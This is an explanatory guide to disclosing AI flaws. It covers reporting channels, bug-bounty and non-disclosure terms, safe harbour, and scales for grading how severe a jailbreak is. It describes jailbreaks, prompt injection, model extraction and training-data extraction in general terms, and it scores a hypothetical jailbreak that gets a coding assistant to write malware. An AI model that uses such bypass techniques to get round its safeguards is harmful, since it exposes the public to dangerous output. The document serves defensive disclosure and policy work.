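# How to disclose AI vulnerabilities that involve proprietary architectures or sensitive training data

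## What vulnerability disclosure is and what AI changes

Vulnerability disclosure means telling other people about a weakness in a computer system so that someone can repair it, ideally before attackers exploit it. The main parties are the finder, who discovers the weakness and reports it, and the developer (security guides usually say "vendor"), who built the affected product and can change it. Sometimes a third party, called a coordinator, passes the report to everyone affected and helps them agree on dates.

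The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ordered its creation in November 1988 after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the early internet. CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities ever since, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD* (coordinated vulnerability disclosure). In November 2023, the institute formed a sister team for threats and incidents involving AI, as the university announced in *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*.

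### One ordinary bug, from report to advisory

In an invented but typical case, a researcher feeds damaged files to a popular PDF reader and finds that one of them makes the program write past the end of its allotted memory, a mistake called a buffer overflow. Whoever wrote the file can then run commands on the victim's computer. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* lists phases adapted from the international standard ISO/IEC 30111, and the PDF bug goes through them in order: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

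The researcher sends the developer the file, the version number and the steps that reproduce the crash. The developer's security team opens the file on a test machine, sees the same crash and ranks the report against the others waiting. An engineer traces the fault to a missing length check and adds one, and the researcher confirms that the file no longer causes the crash. Everyone involved keeps the flaw secret during this process. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises setting up beforehand a private place to develop the patch and an embargo list of people who get early warning.

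On an agreed day the developer releases the patched version with an advisory, a public notice that names the affected versions and tells users what to install. The bug usually gets a CVE identifier, a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue led by the US organisation MITRE. Scanning tools match installed software against CVE entries, so the people who have to install the patch can miss a bug without one. If the faulty code had been in a library that other PDF readers also used, the researcher might have needed help from a coordinator. CERT/CC suggests using one when several developers are likely to be affected and the people already involved doubt they can reach the rest.

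### The argument over secrecy

The quiet period in that story is an embargo, an agreed time during which everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret. Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can repair a flaw before telling the public. The opposing approach, full disclosure, means publishing the analysis to everyone as early as possible. Locksmiths had the same argument in the nineteenth century, over whether knowledge of locks' weaknesses should stay within the trade.

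Advocates of full disclosure point out that customers who don't know about a vulnerability can't demand a patch or stop using the product until one arrives, so the developer has little reason to hurry. They add that attackers may already know about it. Defenders of embargoes reply that most users can't act on a technical analysis until there is a patch, but even an unskilled attacker can copy it right away. CERT/CC likewise says that a warning without any course of action can give attackers the advantage while the vulnerability remains open.

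A short embargo does users little harm if nobody but the finder knows about the bug, but it leaves them exposed and uninformed if somebody else does. The finder can seldom tell which is true. CERT/CC's working assumption is that what one person can find, somebody else can find too, and it warns that leaks become more likely as an embargo lengthens and more people join it. The usual compromise in software is an embargo with a public deadline, often 90 days, after which the finder may publish whether or not a fix exists. Signs that attackers are already using the flaw are a reason to move faster.

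### The parts of an AI system

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is a very large calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Its *architecture* specifies which operations the calculation contains, how many layers they are arranged in, and how they connect. Its *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that those operations use to produce the output. A training program adjusts the weights little by little until the model's outputs fit the *training data*, a huge collection of text, images or other material. Many developers keep all three secret, and the training data may also include private or illegal material collected unintentionally. A developer may also add *safeguard classifiers*, separate AI systems that check the model's inputs or outputs and block dangerous ones.

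The accuracy of a vulnerability report can depend on whether it describes the model or the product that contains it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a product that contains a language model capable of producing hate speech and a detector that blocks it. A report of hate speech would be correct about the model but wrong about the product.

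### What goes wrong when the product is a model

The PDF bug was easy to handle because the file either worked or it didn't, the cause was one missing check, and adding that check fixed the bug. None of this is reliably true of flaws in AI models.

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), written partly by people at CERT/CC, is the fullest early account of the mismatch. It considers what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers like any other bug. Its test case is a notice CERT/CC had already published that attackers can cause arbitrary mistakes in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights. It was unclear whom to notify, because gradient descent has no owner and no list exists of the products that depend on it. Nor did anyone know a safe way to train a model with it. The problem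 qualified for a number under a literal reading of the CVE rules, but several authors and CERT/CC's analysts felt that it was a general category of weakness. The paper leaves the matter unresolved.

Assigning CVE numbers to individual trained models would make it clearer what each report covers, but would hardly make repair more likely. Spring and colleagues reported that, when they wrote, every trained model fell to an attacker who knew its defences, so every released model would have an open CVE entry for an unknown length of time. Researchers could demonstrate a failure without being able to say which lines of code to change, because the behaviour comes from the weights as a whole rather than from a coding error such as a missing length check.

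Even demonstrating an AI flaw is harder because a model's responses can vary. It may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. Cattell and colleagues compare the situation to a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some messages. A report of one missed message is much less useful than a simple, repeatable method of getting past the filter. Someone who finds an AI flaw therefore often has to show how frequently it occurs and over what sample, and the developer can dispute the sample. Many models also run as online services whose version numbers users never see. Once the developer has changed the model, outsiders may be unable to reproduce the failure.

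Patches for machine-learning flaws are also often partial, and they can cost money or reduce performance, according to an early analysis by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. CSET advised finders to stress mitigations, which reduce harm without removing the cause, and to inform users as well as developers. This is an argument against long embargoes, since secrecy achieves little if no full repair is coming. The argument is strongest where users can protect themselves. They can't do so when the danger is that someone else will extract weapons advice from a chatbot. CSET also judged attacks on machine learning to be brittle, citing obstacles such as varied lighting and noisy data transmission. That finding doesn't apply to a *jailbreak*, an input or method that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to block, because someone typing into a chat window faces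 neither obstacle.

Academic research on attacking machine learning developed under what Spring and colleagues call a "zero notification paradigm", in which researchers published attacks without warning anyone who built or used the affected systems. They cite a count of more than 1,900 papers since 2014 and predict that this habit will conflict with the embargoes used in security. Practice has since changed, though unevenly. Cattell and colleagues describe a 2023 case in which researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing. Yet Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a study of AI reporting systems, find that many jailbreaks are still posted straight to social media. They attribute this partly to the difficulty that even experienced researchers have in finding reporting channels.

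Not everyone accepts that AI needs its own rules. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Lai and Spring, who also listed the difficulties above, argue that AI is a type of software system. Likewise, CERT/CC first listed disclosure challenges for internet-connected devices and later judged many of them common to AI and other new systems. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes a related view, without settling the dispute, that only the outcome matters. On this view, a command that leaks private data exploits a vulnerability, whether it worked on a database or on a language model.

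The outcome view seems right for leaks of that kind, and the ordinary disclosure process can mostly handle them. The process works much less well when no traditional security goal is at stake. A jailbreak, for example, can matter a good deal without breaching anyone's account or corrupting anyone's files. Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that only 18% addressed AI risks. Vulnerabilities framed as breaches of traditional security goals were in scope 91% of the time, compared with 27% for jailbreaks.

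### From "vulnerability" to "flaw"

Cattell and colleagues propose a wider term, *flaw*, which they define as any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The definition of vulnerability that they take from the CVE programme requires an exploitable weakness that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, so it doesn't cover a hiring model that marks down one group of applicants. CERT/CC's own definition is looser and covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Cattell and colleagues want developers to state a model's intent and scope in its model card, the public document that describes the model. Under their proposal, a finder whose report the developer rejects could appeal to an independent panel.

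This definition depends on a card that the developer writes, so a developer who promises little has few flaws to answer for. Cattell and colleagues note how sparse one Mistral model's card was. To address this problem, they include a clause that brings widespread uses into scope even if the developer never planned for them. Longpre and colleagues don't rely on the card. They define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A workable distinction is to use "flaw" for any such condition or behaviour and "vulnerability" for a flaw that someone can exploit to cause harm.

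The objection to the wider term comes from the people who receive the reports and have to read them all. Cattell and colleagues expect plain model errors to make up a large share of them, and biased samples can make a sound model look bad. Severity scores may not help sort the reports. Spring and colleagues applied the standard scoring system, which assumes a reasonable worst case, to the gradient-descent problem and got 10.0, the maximum. They expected most flaws in trained models to be rated critical too, which would cause friction for the people handling reports if many arrived together. They forecast no more than several hundred entries a year, compared with some 20,000 for software, but they were counting known weaknesses in trained models, before millions of people were using chatbots and could report problems with them.

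Longpre and colleagues concede that broad intake needs more structure. Their reporting system, FLARE-AI, opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear. This is a sensible reply to the objection, but Longpre and colleagues leave testing its effect on sorting times to future work. A narrow definition also has a drawback, because it leaves some finders with reports that nobody accepts.

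### Three conditions that call for special handling

Most AI flaws need no more secrecy than the PDF bug did. In *controlled coordination*, a stricter form of the process, each party receives only the details its task requires. This makes sense under any of three conditions.

**Evidence of a vulnerability can reveal a secret design.** Spring and colleagues note that attackers have, in special cases, rebuilt a model exactly by sending it carefully chosen queries. The proof that such an attack works is a copy of what the developer was protecting. Developers might resist even a CVE number, arguing that it reveals to competitors which algorithm they use. A developer may also hold confidential data that refutes a report, and for that case Cattell and colleagues would let the appeal panel inspect the data without publishing it.

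**The evidence can itself be dangerous or illegal.** A transcript proving that a model gives usable instructions for a weapon also contains those instructions. The law may forbid a finder to possess or submit child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic, even as proof of a vulnerability. Longpre and colleagues found that few of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed gave any guidance on this. Finders of ordinary bugs are advised to send everything the developer needs to reproduce the problem, but doing so with this material could be a crime.

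**Many people could exploit the flaw against many systems.** A working jailbreak is often just text, which anyone can copy. Some flaws are also transferable, meaning that they affect models other than the one in which they were found. (Longpre and colleagues call these flaws "universal", but a *universal jailbreak* is one that works across a wide range of harmful requests to a model.) The finder then has to notify every developer separately, because recipients do not by default pass reports on. Flaws that affect many systems most need to stay secret during repair, but experience with shared flaws in ordinary software suggests that they are also the least likely to. CERT/CC says that the chance that an embargo fails grows dramatically with each added party, and it recommends shorter embargoes for large cases.

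No adopted standard appears to cover all three conditions. ISO/IEC 30111 covers vulnerability handling in information technology generally, and in June 2026 Longpre and colleagues wrote that ISO and ETSI, a European standards body, were still developing standards for reporting AI flaws. FLARE-AI, a tool rather than a standard, partly covers the conditions. It directs finders of child sexual abuse material to the proper authorities and can send other reports to several developers and coordinators at once, including CERT/CC. Its three opening questions do not cover whether the evidence would expose a developer's design.

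## Getting a report to the developer

Piao and colleagues found that 96 of the 264 AI companies they studied (36%) offered no way to report a vulnerability, not even a security contact address. They took the companies from nine categories of AI products listed by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They acknowledge that they may have missed a few channels, but someone trying to report a flaw would probably have missed those too.

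Another 40% of the companies ran bug bounties, which pay for valid reports, and 16% ran disclosure programmes that accept reports without paying. The remaining 21 companies gave little more than a contact address. Among companies that provide the underlying models, 8% had no reporting channel, which is far below the average. The figure was 68% for companies selling data science and machine-learning platforms.

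A reporting channel doesn't help if the developer's policy excludes the flaw. Piao and colleagues counted how many policies accepted or excluded each type of AI flaw. Nine policies accepted model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it, and one excluded it. Ten accepted prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in its input, and four excluded it. More policies excluded than accepted harmful or insecure output (12 to 10), jailbreaks (8 to 3), and hallucinations (6 to 1), which are false statements that a model presents as fact. These counts are small, and the one for jailbreaks covers only 11 policies.

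Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because full mitigation may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense for account security, where the person at risk is another user of the service, but not for a jailbreak that yields weapons instructions, because the people at risk may never have used the service.

A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. Such companies were the largest group in the study, at 115. One of them, the coding tool maker Cursor, has patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code. Policies also change quickly. More than fifteen companies revised their AI terms in the first eight months of 2025, so a finder should read the live policy rather than a summary.

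### Choosing a channel

The right channel depends on what failed. If one customer can read another's data, the report belongs in the developer's ordinary security channel, even if a language model caused the leak. A company can list that channel in security.txt, a short file at a standard location on its website. The format requires only a contact and an expiry date, as TechInformed points out, so the file may not make clear which flaws the contact handles.

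The contact link in Anthropic's file, for example, opens a submission form for its bug bounty, which covers code and infrastructure and excludes jailbreaks. In the bounty's May 2026 policy, Anthropic asks finders to email jailbreaks to an address for model bugs. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025 and linked from the same file, lists a user safety address instead. A finder who isn't sure which address is current can ask before sending anything dangerous.

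Other developers divide reports among channels differently. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI had more than one reporting route for some kinds of flaw. Google's AI vulnerability bounty accepted three of Google's four categories of prompt attack, and reports of content violations went elsewhere.

A finder may also not know which company to tell. Many products run on a model that another company built, and users may not know which one. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies selling such products either forward reports to the model's developer or name the AI services they depend on. Until they do, a finder can try to reproduce the flaw through the model developer's own website or programming interface. If it appears there too, the model's developer needs a report. If it doesn't, the flaw is more likely to be in the product, although the two routes may have different safeguards.

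If the developer has no reporting channel or doesn't answer, the finder can go to a coordinator. CERT/CC accepts reports of AI flaws, and the US agency CISA runs a similar service for products ranging from software to medical devices. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, CISA aims to publish at the same time as the supplier and the finder.

### What the first report should contain

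Suppose a finder discovers that a chatbot built into a coding tool will give instructions that its developer has promised to block. A screenshot would show that this happened once, but not which system the developer should test. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, the access route and the user's location, which can determine what law applies. The access route matters because the same model may be available on a website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products, and it may have several modes. Most reporting forms had a field for only the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

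The finder in this example should therefore give the name of the coding tool, the model and mode selected in its menu, and the dates of the tests, in case the model has since changed. The finder should describe the effect by naming the rule the output breaks and the people it could hurt, because "the safeguards don't work" is too vague to act on. The finder should also give a rate, such as 14 successes in 20 fresh conversations, and explain what counted as a success.

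The report should also list any other affected systems, marking which ones the finder has tested and which are guesses. In its policy, Anthropic asks finders to report separately to every affected organisation and to cover only one vulnerability per report. It also asks for steps to reproduce the vulnerability, supporting material such as screenshots or scripts, and any recommended fix.

Plans to publish are the easiest detail for finders to forget. A developer that knows the finder is giving a conference talk in three weeks can move the report up the queue. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this information was critical, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms had a place for it. Anthropic's policy asks finders to include it.

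### FLARE-AI's survey and form

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security coordinators and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. However, the study found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Some details are now out of date, as Anthropic has since closed the disclosure programme that the study cites and moved its reports to the bug bounty.

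The reporting forms varied widely in length. OpenAI's form on the Bugcrowd platform had 7 fields, and the form for MITRE's ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI, had 53. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Those who file reports wanted short forms, but those who receive them wanted enough detail to sort and reproduce the problem.

FLARE-AI's form is meant to satisfy both. It has six required fields and a longer optional path of up to 30, and it leaves out questions that don't apply, such as those about malicious use when it isn't plausible. After the finder selects a product, the form links to the developer's relevant policies. It later suggests recipients and produces a structured file that other organisations' software can read. The finder can download this file and send it privately, or have FLARE-AI send it to chosen recipients.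 By default, FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy or ask who the finder is.

The evidence that the form works is still thin. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and their complaints about ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options led to changes. These tests improved the form but didn't measure whether developers repair flaws any faster, and even a better form can't oblige anyone to answer. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that most of the organisations they consulted were North American or European, that some recipients will still need to ask follow-up questions, and that small developers may struggle to adopt the machine-readable format.

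### Open programmes and invitation-only bounties

The terms of a programme can matter to a finder as much as its scope. The table compares four programmes whose main terms are known. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report the terms of OpenAI's bounty and Anthropic's cyber programme in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. The terms of the biological bounty come from Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026).

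| Programme | Who can report | What it accepts | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general bug bounty | Anyone with a HackerOne account and not under US sanctions | Vulnerabilities in code and infrastructure | The vulnerability, once Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that unlock help with cyberattacks | The finding, after coordinating the date with Anthropic |
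| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Universal jailbreaks that extract detailed information about biological threats | That the programme exists and that they took part |
| OpenAI's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Jailbreaks that produce weapons-related output | No prompts, outputs, findings or communications without consent |

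Google has no equivalent programme for jailbreaks. It told finders that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on reporting tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, the thumbs-down button offered labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" but gave no acknowledgement, and the form for illegal content came with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither tool had a place to describe a method rather than a single bad response, which is a serious omission for universal jailbreaks because the method is what the finder needs to report.

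Invitation-only bounties offer things that an open inbox can't. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. It gives accepted participants the harmful biological questions that a successful jailbreak must get the model to answer, and free access to a model with its current safeguards, so everyone attacks the same target. But applicants have to wait for admission, and Anthropic alone decides what qualifies, using an internal rubric.

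The open cyber programme pays nothing, but it leaves finders free to tell other affected developers. Anthropic announced it alongside a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, after making Fable 5 available again. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly cut off access to the model days after launch over an alleged jailbreak. The timing fits that explanation, but one episode at one company is limited evidence. The programme does show that a developer can accept reports of dangerous jailbreaks without requiring finders to keep them secret permanently.

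### The argument over non-disclosure agreements

Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, and Gleave, who heads the testing organisation FAR.AI, object mainly to the agreements' lack of an end date. An ordinary embargo ends when the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes, but Anthropic's agreement bars finders from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a finder who signs may not be free to warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw. Governments and the public also can't see how often safeguards fail or how long fixes take.

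Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that safety is a good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret until the developer has blocked it. This reason can still apply after the fix, because the developer may have blocked one wording while close variants still work. Bounty participants may also see confidential material that an outside finder never would. In an earlier programme, for instance, Anthropic had participants attack safeguard classifiers that it had not yet deployed.

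These reasons justify keeping prompts, test questions and unreleased safeguards secret, but they don't justify stopping a finder from saying, a year after the repair, that a universal jailbreak existed and took the developer six weeks to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that in practice the agreements protect developers' reputations more than the public. That is an inference about motive that the agreements' wording can't prove, but the wording is certainly broader than safety requires.

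They propose a narrower agreement that would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let a finder describe the work in general terms after the repair or after a reasonable period. It would also make exceptions for telling governments and other developers whose models have the same flaw. This seems a clear improvement, but the proposal doesn't mention test questions or unreleased classifiers, which developers would reasonably want to keep confidential too. It also doesn't define "general terms", and a skilled reader may be able to rebuild some jailbreaks from a one-sentence description.

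Broad agreements may also reduce the number of reports. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on the Hacker News forum who was reluctant to sign one for OpenAI's biological bounty. A single comment is weak evidence of how many capable testers stay away, and nobody appears to have counted them.

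Under Anthropic's policies, a finder outside the bounties can report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons by email without signing anything, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far when they write that such a finder has nowhere to send it. But the finder can't count on a useful reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He used the company's address for model issues and received only an automated response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to such silence, since a written record of a known risk could help someone prove negligence. They offer no case in which a developer ignored a report for that reason, and having too few staff to answer reports would produce the same result.

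### What government agencies advise

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) have written principles for programmes that handle what they call safeguard bypasses, meaning jailbreaks and similar methods. They distinguish bounty programmes from disclosure programmes and, according to Professional Security, draw partly on AISI's experience of judging a public contest in attacking AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises their advice, which is to define the scope so that participants know what counts as success, deal with weaknesses found internally before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. Unique report numbers and tools for copying and sharing would help with tracking.

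Following the advice on internal review saves everyone work. A developer that opens a programme too early will pay outsiders to find problems its own staff could have found, and the important reports will be harder to pick out among the rest. The two agencies warn that sorting reports can be costly and that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer. They do not say how public such programmes should be, a question on which developers and their critics disagree.

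In July 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the UK took a firmer line. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) advises suppliers to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and open their programmes to the public. It also advises them to specify the minimum contents of a report, consider accepting anonymous reports, and acknowledge each report within a set time, such as two or three business days. The guide is for makers of software and online services in general, so it doesn't cover whether a biological jailbreak deserves an exception. An agreement limited to dangerous details wouldn't be a blanket one, so the narrower version above seems compatible with the guide.

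The agencies also want reports kept separate from customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident. A thumbs-down button has much the same weakness. A badly marked channel had recently caused problems for CISA itself. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that a researcher at the security company GitGuardian found the agency's cloud access keys in a public code repository and sent nine notification emails that went unanswered. CISA learned of the problem in May 2026, when a reporter asked about it, and later admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined".

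### Safe harbour

A finder may hesitate to report a flaw because the report describes what they did to someone else's system, which may have broken the terms of service or a law against computer intrusion. *Safe harbour* is a developer's promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that didn't.

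CISA's guide includes a sample clause in which the supplier declares that research following its policy is authorised and promises not to pursue or recommend legal action. This declaration matters because anti-hacking laws generally depend on whether the activity was authorised. If somebody else sues the finder, the supplier will make the authorisation known. This may help in court, but it can't stop the lawsuit. One developer's promise also doesn't protect a finder who tests the same jailbreak on a competitor's model.

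The protection depends on following the rules, and rules written for ordinary software can fit AI badly. The guide lists repeatedly accessing a system among the activities a supplier might prohibit. That makes sense for a server, where one break-in is enough to show the vulnerability exists, but the finder in the earlier example needed 20 conversations to measure how often the jailbreak worked. If a developer copied the list unchanged, that finder could lose protection for testing properly.

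Anthropic's safe harbour clause protects research carried out "in accordance with this Policy", but in that policy Anthropic excludes adversarial testing of models from scope while welcoming jailbreak reports by email. It isn't clear whether someone who finds a jailbreak and reports it is protected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make the same complaint about the industry generally, noting that searching for harmful outputs already violates developers' usage policies. Participants in Anthropic's invitation-only bounty have the clearest authorisation, with explicit permission to attack the model provided for testing, but they have agreed not to publish. A developer could remove this trade-off between authorisation and publication by extending safe harbour to good-faith jailbreak research and stating whether it might still suspend the finder's account, since a promise about legal action doesn't cover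 suspension.

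## Grading how dangerous a flaw is

Once a developer has reproduced a reported flaw, it has to grade how dangerous the flaw is. The grade determines how closely it guards the evidence and how fast it makes repairs. A high grade justifies calling engineers in at night, showing the full prompt to only a handful of people, and installing a crude block that also inconveniences legitimate users. If the grade is low, the developer can handle the report in its normal order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) ties the response to the grade. For the worst class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids, Anthropic promises to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

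Ordinary software has a standard scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Spring and colleagues used it to score the gradient-descent problem at 10.0. As *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) explains, CVSS separates a vulnerability's lasting properties from those that change over time, such as whether an exploit or a patch exists. Jailbreaks had no agreed scale. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in September 2025 the UK's NCSC and AISI still listed the severity of jailbreaks as a research question, especially where the grader doesn't know how people will use the model.

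### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which uses four axes to grade jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It wrote the draft with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving trusted organisations a less restricted model for defensive work.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
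|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools, including weaker models, do as well | Output at expert level, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or tasks the same technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort separates knowing the technique from a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
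| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeping it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to hack, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker must be at prompting. Capability gain is lower if most of the vulnerabilities that a jailbroken model lists are false, because an expert still has to pick out the real ones.

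The grader adds the four scores, and the sum gives one of five bands: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below, and calls the scale logarithmic "in spirit". Adding makes some sense on such a scale, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. But unlike a product, a sum can be above zero when one of the numbers is zero, so Anthropic has a special rule for capability gain. If that score is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however public or easy the technique may be.

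*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. A jailbreak that yields a textbook SQL injection, a way of slipping database commands into a web form, gets CJS-0 because common tutorials already teach it.

Under Anthropic's scheme, the grader may raise the level after adding up the scores, but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that the total can understate the danger. For example, a jailbreak that works on one target and is known only to a trusted reporter scores nothing for breadth or discoverability, even if its single output is an unknown critical vulnerability in software that millions of organisations run. The grader may also raise the level if the jailbreak can't be fixed soon, or if it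 becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed findings.

The one-way rule stops graders from subtracting from the total, but a grader who wants a low result can still choose a low score for capability gain, which involves much of the judgement.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, later released version 1.0 of a similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it has nearly the same four components, each scored from 0 to 3. The Forum advises against relying on this version yet and is taking comments until December 21, 2026.

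Unlike the CJS draft, the Forum states that a score of zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and it leaves such cases to a platform's usual policies and to ordinary cybersecurity ratings. The Forum also departs from the draft by defining the top score for capability gain as attack capabilities close to those of a model running without safeguards. Read literally, this definition could give the same top score to jailbreaks of a strong model and a weaker one, although the strong model would be far more useful to an attacker.

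### How the same flaw changes grade

Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the widely used Java logging library Log4j, became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it that month, before any other tool could, and assigns the jailbreak a serious grade. It then imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell in the same way today. The grade drops to CJS-0 because every scanner now detects the vulnerability, so the capability gain is zero.

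A CJS grade therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison, or nobody can check it later. CVSS avoids part of this problem by keeping the metrics that can change separate from the rest. Choosing the comparison is also hard. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question for AI risk assessment generally.

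Competitors' safeguards can also move the baseline. In one of Tom's Hardware's examples, an attacker's alternatives include language models with weaker protection. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost roughly $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If graders count those models as existing tools, weak protection at one company lowers the grade of a jailbreak at another. The lower grade fairly reflects how much danger the second jailbreak adds, but it would be a poor reason for the second company to delay fixing it.

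A flaw is less dangerous if its output is already available elsewhere, but more dangerous if the method of exploiting it is widely known. Suppose a finder can make a coding assistant discover vulnerabilities that public tools miss, and can use the same technique to make it write malware. Steering the model takes skill, and finding the technique required an expensive specialist setup. The finder has told only the developer. The table scores this hypothetical flaw using the Forum's 0-to-3 ratings and adds them up.

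| Stage | Capability gain | Scope | Ease of deployment | Ease of discovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| The method leaks | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Someone publishes a script that automates it | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| A free model does the same work without a jailbreak | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

The leak adds three points even though the model hasn't changed. On Anthropic's scale, too, discoverability would rise from zero to the maximum. Ease of weaponization wouldn't change, because Anthropic scores it assuming the attacker already has the recipe. It would rise only when the script appeared.

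The low starting grade is a weakness in both scales. A finder who keeps quiet gets a less urgent repair than one who posts the method online, which rewards the wrong behaviour. The low grade also depends on nobody else finding the technique, and CERT/CC works on the assumption that somebody will. Anthropic's wording seems to allow a zero for a simple technique that a reporter is keeping secret. A cautious developer could work out both totals on the first day and plan its repair around the higher one. It could also base the discovery score on a measured cost, like FAR.AI's dollar figures, instead of on who currently knows the technique.

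### Four other axes, and a formula

Ben Hayum, a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a different set of axes a few days before Anthropic published its own. The axes in CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) are *universality*, *depth*, *unlocks* and *diffusion*. He wants the government to use them to assess reported jailbreaks.

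Unlocks corresponds roughly to capability gain, since content that is already available counts for little. Universality is like breadth but covers a wider range, from a single prompt, to many prompts in one domain, to many prompts across several domains. One jailbreak could therefore get credit for unlocking both cyber and biological help. Diffusion covers who can obtain or reproduce the method, and it usefully distinguishes publishing a prompt from publishing a technique that readers must still turn into one.

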